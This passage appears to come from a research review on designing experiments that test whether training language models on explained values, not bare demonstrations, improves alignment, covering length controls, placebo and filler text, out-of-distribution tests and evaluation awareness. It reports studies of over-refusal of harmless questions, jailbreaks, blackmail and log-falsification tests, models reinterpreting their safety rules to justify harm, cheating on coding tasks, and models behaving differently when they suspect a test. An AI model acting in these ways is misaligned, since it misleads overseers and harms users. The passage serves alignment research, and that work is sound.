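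Repeating the Bare arm's data matches the token count and keeps the situations the same, but the repetition itself can affect the model. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined models that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions. After twenty further updates on answers alone, they lost about 70 percentage points of accuracy, while comparison models lost 2 to 4. Some arithmetic models lost about 18 points after only 3.3 passes, although one 9-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on mathematics lost nothing. A Bare arm that repeats its data might therefore do well at first and then deteriorate in a later training stage, which would make explanations look better than they are.

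*Placebo text* is added training text that matches an explanation in length and topic but leaves out the reason being tested. It is the only option in the table that matches the Explained arm in every column, but the added text may have effects of its own.

The placebo comparison and the comparison with more items are both worth running. The first tests whether the content of the reasons matters, and the second tests whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on reasons or on more examples. Reasons could beat a placebo and still be a worse use of the budget than more examples.

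### How longer responses dilute the action

The share of tokens on the action matters because of how fine-tuning works. Training lowers a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the response:

*Loss* = −Σ log *P*(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The loss sums over every token in the response with equal weight. In the example, the action supplies a quarter of the terms in a Bare response but only a tenth in an Explained one. Its share of the loss will differ somewhat from these fractions because some tokens are harder to predict than others. Where the training code averages the loss over tokens, the action has less influence on each gradient step in the Explained arm. This works against explanations, so an experiment matched by items doesn't favour them in every respect.

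Shi, Kou and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) that long reasoning can crowd out a short final answer in this way. They trained five models on mathematics and question answering, first in the ordinary way and then with only the answer counting towards the loss. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage raised the combined score for accuracy and format from 0.76 to 0.80. Training on the answers alone from the start usually made answers more accurate, but it damaged the format so badly that the same model's combined score fell to 0.50.

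An experimenter could correct the dilution by counting each action token three times in the Explained arm, which would restore the action's share of the total weight to 25%, since 300 ÷ (300 + 900) = 0.25. If explanations help only after this correction, the reasons were useful but the extra text had left the behaviour with too little weight in training.

### The effort that goes into the text

Token counts don't measure how much work went into each token. In the advice data of Kutasov and colleagues, for example, a second pass over the responses produced most of the benefit. If a model drafts and rewrites every explanation, the same model should also draft and rewrite the Bare responses, with instructions to improve everything except the reasons.

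Who wrote the training text can matter more than whether it is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people, even when the stronger model's final answers were wrong. One possible reason is that people's writing is further from what a model would produce itself. An experiment that paired human-written Bare responses with model-written explanations could therefore find a large benefit that had nothing to do with reasons.

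It is better to build a comparison arm with the right length than to let the lengths differ and adjust for them statistically afterwards. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), an experiment on how explanations affect people's choices, gives a good argument for this. An explanation that describes a benefit is longer because it describes the benefit, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

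### Longer answers during the test

Matching the training text does not control the length of answers during the test. A model trained on 1,000-token responses may write several hundred tokens of reasons before it acts, and any gain could come from writing those reasons first.

In *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models solving mathematics problems in Bangla, training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers lengthened one model's average output from 23 tokens to 383 and another's from 7 to 373. Both models did no better on problems like the training data, but they gained 20 to 28 points on problems from outside it. The longer output alone might have produced this pattern, which people would cite as evidence that reasons generalise if the study were about values.

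Two simple changes to the test help to separate these possibilities:

| Change to the test | If the Explained arm keeps its advantage | If the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms must act before writing anything else | Training changed the decision itself | The gain depended on writing first |
| Both arms must write about 300 tokens of reasoning before acting | The arms differ in more than how much they write | The Bare arm lacked only the habit of deliberating |

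A cap on length is a cruder version of the first change. If the cap cuts a response off before the model has acted, the experimenter can't tell what the model would have done. Forcing a model to act first also departs from the format it learned, so a fall in the Explained arm's score could be partly due to the unfamiliar format.

### Putting the reason after the action

The experimenter can avoid that problem by putting the action first in the *training* responses of both arms. The reason then comes too late to affect the action during the test, but learning to predict the reason during training can still affect it, because this changes the same weights that the model uses to choose the action.

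Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, using answers alone, reasons followed by answers, or answers followed by reasons. GPT-2, for example, scored 63.1% on one set with answers alone, 67.2% with the reason first and 70.9% with the answer first. Putting the answer first was best in all nine combinations of model and question set. Models trained this way benefited from the reasons without having to write one during the test.

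Earlier work with prompts found the opposite. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training. When the reasoning in the examples came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. The two results are compatible because a prompt can help only through what the model reads and writes at the time, while fine-tuning changes the model. Findings about explanations in prompts therefore don't reliably predict what explanations do in training.

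However, putting the action first has some effect of its own. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. Each refusal combined a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with a reason. They varied the position of the phrase and changed the rest of the response as little as possible. They then asked the models harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a proper answer 39% of the time if the stock phrase had come first in training and 60% if it had come last. On a standard set of truly harmful requests, it complied 2% of the time either way. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock opening teaches a model to react to superficial cues.

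The same experiment compares an Explained arm with a Bare arm, with the refusal first in both. Adding a reason after the stock phrase lowered the rate of proper answers to the harmless questions from 48% to 39% in Llama and from 56% to 49% in Mistral-7B. But it also made both models harder to *jailbreak* (trick into harmful compliance). The score for harmful answers, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in Llama and from 0.27 to 0.16 in Mistral. The responses with reasons were longer, and the comparison has no placebo, so the reasons may not have caused either change.

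Li and colleagues provide some evidence that documents about the spec do more than teach a habit of written reasoning. They made two versions of their demonstrations, with and without written reasoning before the response. Models trained only on the version with reasoning had misalignment rates of 48% (Qwen2.5-32B) and 14% (Qwen3-32B). Models trained on the documents and then on the version without reasoning had lower rates in both cases. The documents taught these models something they could not have learned from demonstrations of reasoning, because they saw none. But these models also trained on more text, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

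Length can also affect the grading. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a study of how language models persuade each other, replaced a model's reasoning with meaningless padding and found that more padding made the model more persuasive. Many alignment tests use a language model as the judge, which may also give longer responses higher scores. Where possible, the experimenter should score the action itself, for example by checking which date the model entered in the log.

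### Filler tokens and the computation they provide

Another way to equalise computation is to give the Bare model the same number of tokens before it acts, but make them meaningless. These *filler tokens* are often dots or counting sequences. Wei and colleagues tried an early version in which models wrote a row of dots before answering, and the models did no better than when they answered directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with dots and also found no gain on eight sets of questions, with slightly worse results on some.

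Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to benefit from meaningless extra text. They trained a very small model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a special kind of addition. The model got every case right when it could write dots before answering, and it failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only after training on solutions that split the problem into parts it could work on at the same time. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, weren't enough.

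More recent models can benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems immediately. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. But the effect varies a great deal. In one arithmetic test, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. They could also read the intermediate results that the model had worked out during the filler by examining its internal activity. Filler placed *before* the question didn't help.

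Filler is therefore a useful control for computation, but experimenters can no longer assume that it does nothing. If a Bare model with 600 tokens of filler behaved as well as an Explained model, extra computation would be enough to explain the gain. If it didn't, the gain could still come from written deliberation, because text lets a model build on earlier steps in a way that dots don't. These results all come from tasks with a correct answer, so they don't show that filler makes a model less likely to falsify a record.

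### Kinds of placebo text

Four kinds of text could replace the explanation in training. In 2022, Lampinen and other researchers used the first three in the table as controls for explanations in a prompt. The fourth, filler, comes from the work on dots.

| Placebo | Example for the dialysis log | What it keeps from the explanation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled explanation | "date noticing false have she way that no was the would of" | Words and length | The words alone may teach the lesson |
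| True but irrelevant statement | "The ward has twelve machines and replaces their filters every spring." | Fluency, length and topic | The model may learn to ramble |
| Explanation from another item | "The tenant will rely on this inventory and has no way to check it." | Fluency, length and the form of a reason | It may teach the same value |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots | Length | The model may use it to compute, or learn an odd style |

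The strongest case for using a placebo comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Some models trained only on the solutions, and others also trained on a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find them. In a third version, every maze came with the record for a different maze. Models trained only on solutions solved 10% of new mazes, those trained with the correct records solved 80%, and those trained with the wrong records solved 83%. Without the third version, the improvement from 10% to 80% would have seemed to come from the content of the records.

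Another pair of models was trained on mazes with loops and tested on cave-like mazes. The model trained with correct records of search steps solved 62%, while the one trained with wrong records solved 95%. Swapping only some of the records made performance worse, but it recovered as the share of swapped records grew. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. An experimenter who uses borrowed explanations should therefore replace all of them, since a mixture could do worse than all-real or all-borrowed explanations and make the real ones look better by comparison. A record of search steps is very different from a reason to be honest, so the result shows what a missing control can hide, but not that the content of reasons for values is irrelevant.

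Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words of their reasons and found that the effect depended on position. When the reason followed the answer, scrambling lowered GPT-2's score only from 70.9% to 69.6%. When the reason came first, the score fell from 67.2% to 34.6%, far below the 63.1% for answers alone. A scrambled placebo before the action would therefore make real explanations look very good, mainly because the scrambled text does harm. When placed after the answer, a few important words from the reason worked as well as the full text, so the benefit seems to have come from linking the question to certain words, without the need for an argument. Wadhwa and colleagues also put meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer. A small number helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens, then declined, and never matched that of real reasons.

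Irrelevant text has helped less in other settings. Lampinen and colleagues gave some of their agents explanations that described the scene correctly but were unrelated to what the agent had done. On the basic tasks, these agents still learned something, but much more slowly than agents with proper explanations. To learn the harder tasks, agents needed explanations of their behaviour. In every experiment, explanations that matched neither the scene nor the behaviour worked no better than having no explanations.

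Kim and Kim made a much smaller change that suits language models well. They compared reasons that name the harmful act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") with generic versions ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal") and kept the rest of the text nearly the same. After training on the specific reasons, Llama properly answered 80% of the harmless questions in one set, compared with 66% after training on the generic ones. It also complied with slightly more harmful requests after training on the specific reasons (4–5% compared with 2–3%). Length can hardly explain the 14-point difference, so the content of a reason can matter. However, the test measures whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which depends on understanding as much as on values.

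An explanation borrowed from another case can still teach the value being tested. The sentence about the tenant gives the wrong reason for the dialysis case, but it still teaches that people rely on records they can't check. If a model trained on it behaved as well as one trained on the sentence about the nurse, the reason may have worked without being tied to the case. A test of whether this value is responsible should borrow a reason about something else, such as saving paper. A fluent but irrelevant statement is probably the best general placebo, and it should come after the action so that it can't disrupt the decision.

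### Rules of the same length

A placebo shows whether reasons are better than useless text, but no developer would choose to train on useless text. The realistic alternative is to spend the same number of words on more detailed instructions, and Li and colleagues tested this alternative directly. They wrote three specs around the same five rules:

- The Rules Spec states each rule and what it requires, without further explanation.
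- The Value-Augmented Spec adds the reasons and motives behind each rule.
- The Rule-Augmented Spec breaks each rule into many subrules and is as long as the Value-Augmented Spec.

Qwen models were trained on documents about each of the three specs and then on demonstrations. The Rules Spec is much shorter than the other two, but all three got the same number of training tokens. The amount of training text therefore can't explain why both additions reduced misaligned behaviour compared with bare rules.

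Li and colleagues also looked at the models' written reasoning for what they call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The rates were:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

The rate fell from 20% with bare rules to 2% with explained values, but adding detail to the bare rules was enough to lower it to 12%. Comparing explained values with the original bare rules therefore exaggerates what the reasons contributed. The better comparison is between the two longer specs, where explained values did better than detailed rules by 10 percentage points in one model and 2 in the other. This is some of the best available evidence that reasons have an effect that an equal amount of other useful text does not.

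This comparison has limits. Policy misuse is one kind of bad reasoning, and a model can misbehave without it. The 2-point gap in Qwen3-32B leaves little room for a difference in either direction. Demonstrations with matching token counts can still differ, so the responses written for the Value-Augmented Spec may have been better in other ways. The result also depends on which subrules the researchers wrote, since rules would look stronger if the subrules happened to cover the situations in the test and weaker if they covered unrelated details.

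### Documents with the opposite lesson

A more drastic control keeps the topic, format and length of the text but reverses its lesson. If documents about badly behaved AIs improve a model as much as documents about well-behaved AIs do, the lesson in the documents can't be the cause of the improvement.

The documents for such a test came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which generated millions of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI takes the aligned action in half of them and the misaligned action in the rest, and the documents discuss why it avoided the alternative. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% of these documents. On questions related to the documents, a model trained without them chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Aligned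 documents reduced this to 9%, and misaligned documents raised it to 51%. But after all the models had gone through the same later training, the one trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on neither kind, although not as well as the one trained on aligned documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated the test on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. None received safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect. The three copies ended up with similar general abilities.

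On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found.

The order did not hold across seven chat evaluations, which included tests of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and the blackmail scenario. The models with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. Aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, while misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both models did substantially better than the model without documents on those two evaluations, and at least as well on the other five.

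In the agentic tests, which looked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents had the best score on some tests, including one for falsifying logs, and the worst on another.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient, so that the model more readily recognised when a situation raised the issue. If so, the documents' subject, AI behaviour, mattered much more than what the AIs in them did. The same could be true of explanations. A paragraph about why records must be honest also draws attention to honesty, and a paragraph on the same subject without reasons might do this equally well.

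The experiment doesn't settle whether salience is the right explanation. The third model was trained on no extra documents, instead of 340 million tokens about something else, so the benefit might have come from additional text of any kind. OpenAI also notes that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. The two sets aren't perfect opposites either, since a story about an AI that hides a security flaw can still show that this was wrong. Both sets also mix examples of conduct with discussion of the reasons for it, so the result reflects their combined effect.

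One of the researchers who created the documents responded to OpenAI's results and largely accepted the salience explanation. He thought most of the effect came from making the relevant concepts more prominent, and he saw little sign that the documents had given the model a particular character. He also took the agentic results as evidence that training on descriptions of good conduct doesn't easily produce good conduct in tasks with tools. He was more optimistic about the method itself. He expected better documents to achieve considerably more, because the aligned documents had helped in some of the agentic tests they addressed most directly, and his team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question.

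## What makes a test scenario new to the model?

In OpenAI's experiment, the documents clearly affected answers to the questions closest to them but had hardly any effect in tests with tools. The same training can therefore look successful or useless depending on how much the test differs from the training data. This matters especially when comparing an Explained arm with a Bare arm, since a benefit from explanations may appear only in unfamiliar cases. A test that differs in kind from the training data is an *out-of-distribution test*. It can differ in several ways, and what a success proves depends on which one the experimenter chose.

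### Six kinds of novelty

The examples in this table are for a model trained on refusals like the one in the dialysis log, where the assistant won't enter Friday's date for a check done on Monday.

| What is new | Example | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The supervisor makes the same request in a hurried text message | The model recognises the case without the original phrasing |
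| Topic | A letting agent wants a false date on a flat's inventory | The lesson covers records outside hospitals |
| Format or tools | The assistant updates the log itself through a database that would let it backdate the check | The lesson governs what the model does as well as what it tells people |
| Pressure | The supervisor argues for five turns and warns that a late entry will close the ward | The value can outweigh a cost it never had to outweigh in training |
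| A rule never demonstrated | The documents also require the assistant to sign its corrections, but no training conversation includes a signature | The model can act on a rule it has only read about |
| A conflict never shown | An accurate entry would reveal a patient's diagnosis to staff with no right to know it | The model can weigh honesty against privacy after practising each separately |

New wording is the least demanding kind of novelty. Baines and colleagues had 100 templates for presenting the trading runs in Dispatch, in styles such as memos, letters, tables and telegrams. They used 90 for training and kept 10 for the test, so even their basic results come from layouts that were not in the fine-tuning data. The cheese experiment tests new topics by moving from cheese to transport and fashion.

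A new format can change what the model is able to do. The synthetic conversations that Google DeepMind used for training contained no tool calls, and some of its models became worse at using tools. A model that can't use a tool may invent a reason not to, which a grader could mistake for a principled refusal. Experimenters can catch this by including harmless tasks that need the same tools.

Pressure is easiest to study when its strength can be varied. In Dispatch, the researchers could raise the price of the Charter's crew relative to the cheapest one. As that price rose, models that had read the Charter documents and then trained only on ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing the Charter's crew at about the same rate. This is stronger evidence of a motive than a test at one price would be.

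To test conflicts between values, the experimenter has to keep some pairs of values out of training. For example, training could set honesty against kindness and privacy against safety, and the test could set honesty against privacy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) show how to generate many such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write user requests that force a trade-off between the two values in a pair. They then wrote variants in which the user already favours one of the two values, which makes the request harder to handle.

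In the same study, three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted its principles differently. If a spec doesn't settle a conflict, no answer counts as applying it correctly. The experimenter should therefore keep only the conflicts on which independent judges agree about what the spec requires, and choose them before seeing how either arm responds.

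### Google DeepMind's four tests

Google DeepMind's training conversations each had a single exchange, in which a user asks for difficult advice. The team then chose four tests that each depart from this data in at least one way:

| Test | Turns | Tools | Main difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI delusion validation | Several | No | A user keeps up an adversarial role with escalating delusions |
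| ODCV | One | Yes | An ethical conflict under pressure to perform |
| Agentic misalignment | Several | Yes | Email tools, and a direct conflict of goals or a threat to the model's autonomy |
| Audit Agents | Five | No | An auditor that adapts its approach and can escalate the pressure |

In the delusion test, the model plays a therapist and another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to endorse the client's delusions. ODCV measures whether a model breaks constraints to meet an objective when it has strong incentives to perform. In Audit Agents, an auditing model receives one trait and tries to make the trained model violate it. Before each of the five turns, the auditor decides whether to press harder, ease off or try something else.

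Some violations can occur only over several exchanges. One trait concerned whether the model changes its mind merely because the user pushes back. To fail, the model must take a position, the user must object without offering a new argument, and the model must then give way. Describing such an argument in a single prompt doesn't test this, because the model has no earlier answer of its own to abandon. The same applies to the therapist, who may respond sensibly to the first odd remark but endorse the whole delusion ten minutes later.

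Fine-tuning on the synthetic conversations improved results on all four tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. This is good evidence that the training transferred to unfamiliar settings. But each test that adds turns or tools also adds pressure, so a failure could have more than one cause. A model might fail the agentic misalignment test because it can't apply its values to email, because it loses track of them in a long task, or because it won't accept being replaced. Intermediate tests would help separate these causes. They could present the same dilemma in one exchange, then over five turns, then with tools, and finally with a threat to the model.

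### How a test stops being new

A scenario that seems new to researchers may already be familiar to the model, most obviously because it was public before the model's pretraining ended. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by choosing Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for their early pretraining dates. Checking these dates is simple, but it doesn't rule out exposure in later training. Anthropic later trained its production version of Haiku 4.5 on honeypots resembling the test, so an experimenter who wanted an unexposed model would have to start from an earlier checkpoint. If the dates are unknown, researchers can rewrite a published scenario with different characters, a different company and a different but equally strong temptation. A model that behaves much better in the published version than in the rewrite has probably learned to recognise the published one.

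A test scenario can also resemble the training data because the same model wrote both. Zhang and colleagues found that models differ in the style and topics of the requests they write, so they divided the writing among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, told Claude to stop writing users who introduce themselves by name or supply far more context than a real person would, and they banned overused surnames such as Chen and Johnson. If such habits appear in both the training data and the test, they may be enough to prompt the trained behaviour. Researchers can check for this by having several models write the test and reporting the results for each writer separately. An advantage that appears only on scenarios written by the model that wrote the training data is probably a response to style.

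The explanation may itself describe the test case. A memo can state the principle that nurses rely on the log without resolving a particular scenario, but if it adds that the assistant should still refuse when a supervisor promises to archive the log, it gives away the answer to that scenario. Baines and colleagues discarded any document that repeated twelve consecutive words of the rule text, or that used one of the 26 crew names and eight port names they had reserved for testing. Filters like these catch copied text but not paraphrases. To catch paraphrases, a judge could compare each test scenario with the most similar training texts and mark any text that states what to do in that scenario.

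Researchers can also aim training data at a test without describing the test. To produce their advice data, Kutasov and colleagues first told Claude which behaviour worried them, namely a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then listed relevant principles and wrote scenarios to test them. The resulting conversations are very different from the blackmail test, but someone who knew the model's weakness chose their subject matter. The researchers' fictional stories are less targeted, because the prompt that produced them asked only for an AI that follows the constitution. To keep the training data from shaping the test, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), a proposal for training agents on an invented worldview, recommends that the people who write the test have no access to the training texts, which may contain both the arguments a model will face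 and the replies to them.

Finally, a scenario can stop being a fair test if researchers use it to choose their method. Kutasov and colleagues count trying many variants of a dataset among the most important parts of their work, and they compared those variants on the same three honeypots. Even if seven variants were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about 1.35 standard errors better than their true score. With a standard error of 3 points, that is a spurious gain of about 4 points. Luck of this size can't account for a fall from 15% to 3%, but it could produce many of the smaller differences in this literature.

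The remedy is to keep a final test that nobody runs until the method is final. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on honeypots reduced misconduct on the honeypot test but did not improve the held-out measures in their broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Google DeepMind tuned its method on the auditing agent, which is harder to overfit than a fixed set of scenarios because it varies its attack each time. But the agent's results guided the choice of method, so it can no longer serve as an independent test of that method.

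### Invented worlds

Researchers can keep a test out of pretraining data by setting it in an invented world. The Qalvori Charter couldn't have been in any model's pretraining data before it was invented, and nobody else has written down the right answers. An invented world also lets researchers generate scenarios with a script. In Dispatch, the script works out which crew to choose under the Charter and which under the profit rule, and it can adjust the prices until the two choices agree or differ as required.

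New motives are harder to invent for a test world than new names. Baines and colleagues based the Charter loosely on egalitarian principles, which models have already learned, and pretraining text contains many examples of people seeking profit. They concede that it is difficult to separate the world completely from such associations. A test set in an invented world therefore still needs a control model.

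The control also served to balance the prices in Dispatch so that its choices split evenly. If the control already takes the intended action 90% of the time, explanations can add at most 10 points, while a control at 50% leaves room for a large change in either direction. In the dialysis case, one could vary the consequences of an honest entry, from a minute's extra work to a closed ward, until the control is honest about half the time.

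A test balanced for one model may be lopsided for another. After ambiguous demonstrations, the largest Gemma 3 27B control chose the Charter's crew 43% of the time and the cheapest crew 47%, while the largest control of the 12-billion-parameter model chose them 22% and 69% of the time. The experimenter should balance the test separately for each model, using scenarios that won't appear in the final test.

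The rival motives also have to be independent. They were not in the early version of Dispatch, where the Charter left some choices open. In the final version, the Charter ends with a tie-break on registry rank, which is unique to each crew, so it allows exactly one choice if any crew qualifies. The researchers found the fault by running evaluations on a model they had already trained. They now recommend writing simple tests in advance, like programmers' unit tests, to confirm that a model behaves as expected in easy cases.

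The same fault could easily arise in a test of honesty. If the honest entry is the quickest to make in 80% of scenarios, a model that only minimizes effort will score 80%. Before training, the experimenter can list plausible rival motives, work out the action each would lead to in every scenario, and drop the scenarios where a rival motive and honesty lead to the same action.

### Rules that appear in the documents but not in the demonstrations

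Dispatch also provides the best-controlled test of a rule that was never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with ones that openly followed the Charter even when another crew was cheaper. The Charter documents covered all seven of its clauses, but only five ever decided the outcome in these demonstrations. The other two were the limit of three runs a week and a tie-break in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter.

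The documents made no difference on the five demonstrated clauses. In scenarios that turned on one of the two withheld clauses, models chose the Charter's crew at these rates:

| Model | Ordinary text, then demonstrations | Charter documents, then the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents clearly taught GLM-4.5-Air something that the demonstrations could not. The controls' scores of 19% and 26% needn't reflect any knowledge of the missing clauses, since a model that had not been taught the deferral rule could skip to the next tie-break and sometimes pick the right crew by coincidence. But even the model trained on the documents scored only 53%, so in nearly half of the cases it broke a rule it had read about. The 11-point gain in Gemma is less certain because it comes from single training runs and is smaller than the 17-point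 spread among that model's controls.

The withheld clauses were left out of the fine-tuning, but they weren't new to the model because the documents included worked examples of clerks applying them. The experiment also compared training with the documents to training without them, so it can't show whether reasons help a model follow a rule it hasn't seen demonstrated.

The result was less encouraging in a second invented world, where training on examples of some rules made models less likely to use the others. Python 4 is a fictional version of the programming language with its own odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Baines and colleagues described eight of these rules in documents but demonstrated only four. Before any demonstrations, the largest model applied the other four rules 75% of the time in questions written to call for them. This fell to 68% after training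 on 256 examples and to 50% after 1,024. In the smallest model it fell from 48% to 9%. Models that had not been given the documents almost never used these rules, so some of the documents' effect survived.

The researchers first thought they had found the opposite, because the models were solving more of the programming problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. But nearly all of the models' solutions to these problems were workarounds, such as multiplying two matrices step by step instead of using the language's built-in operator. A test of values can mislead in the same way. An assistant that never opens the maintenance log won't falsify it, so the test has to check both that the model avoided the false entry and that it made the honest one.

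### Can the distance from the training data be measured?

It would help to be able to say that one test is twice as far from the training data as another. The closest thing to such a measure comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others. If *a* is a model's score on value B before training on value A, and *a′* is its score afterwards, then:

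*Transfer from A to B* = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*), when the score rises

This is the share of the remaining gap that the training closed. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. When the score falls, the change is divided by *a* instead.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the transfer between values without doing the training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity while it applied each value predicted transfer much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because any such measure gives each pair of values a single score, while training on value A may affect value B more than training on B affects A.

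A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but an experimenter could still use the method to choose test values that are likely to be far from the trained one. This would work better than guessing from the descriptions. However, the method only measures the distance between *values*, so it can't be used to determine whether a backdated inventory is further from the dialysis log than a database task is, when both involve honesty.

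For scenarios, a practical substitute is to measure how much the Bare arm improves on each test. If plain demonstrations cut false entries from 40% to 10% in the inventory test but only to 36% in the database test, the database test is further from the training data for this purpose. Apparent similarity can be misleading, as the small effect of the plain honeypot transcripts showed. The experimenter should rank the tests using one set of Bare runs and compare the arms using another. Otherwise, a Bare run that did badly by chance would make a test look distant and also make explanations look helpful in it.

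### When the model suspects a test

One drawback of unfamiliar and invented scenarios is that they often look like tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included suspicions of being tested, such as "I think you're testing me", in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange or unusual.

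*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that it is being tested from simulation awareness, the belief that its surroundings aren't real. A model that thinks a company is fictional may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test overstates its misconduct, while a model that thinks someone is checking its ethics may behave unusually well, so the test understates it. In the investigation's simulated environments, most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated.

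*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on how much these suspicions change behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voiced suspicion had little causal effect on open-weight models' benchmark answers, but Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. The review also describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested.

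That last finding matters most when comparing two arms. If both arms are equally suspicious, awareness may shift both scores without creating a difference between them. But documents that explain an AI's values often discuss oversight, safety testing and famous failures, which could make the Explained arm better at spotting a test. That arm would then behave better for a reason unrelated to its values, and counting the transcripts that mention a test wouldn't reveal this. Audits should therefore check the documents for descriptions of evaluations, and placebo documents should mention evaluations as often as the explanatory ones do.

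The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that suspect a test of their capabilities, such as following a word limit, from models that suspect a test of their safety. A single awareness rate combines the two. Dispatch may have an advantage here because it contains no blackmail or dying executive. A model that recognises the sea traders as fictional has little reason to think anyone is testing its ethics, although it may treat the exercise as a puzzle.

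Realism checks can remove some of the clues that a scenario is a test, and the simplest check is to ask people. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had 100 participants rate test scenarios for realism, with five ratings per scenario, and the average was 4.1 out of 5. But people may not notice what gives a test away to a model. Anthropic added an automatic check to Petri, its tool in which one model audits another, to detect unrealistic behaviour by the auditor at every turn. Anthropic expects this to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

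*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better user prompts did not make whole audits harder to tell from real use, because the harmful subject matter and the unnatural course of the conversations still stood out. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had more success in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* by supplying the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. They measured how often a judge comparing an audit with a real interaction mistook the audit for the real one, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The audited models' rate of cheating on coding tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic audits had not badly distorted that behaviour.

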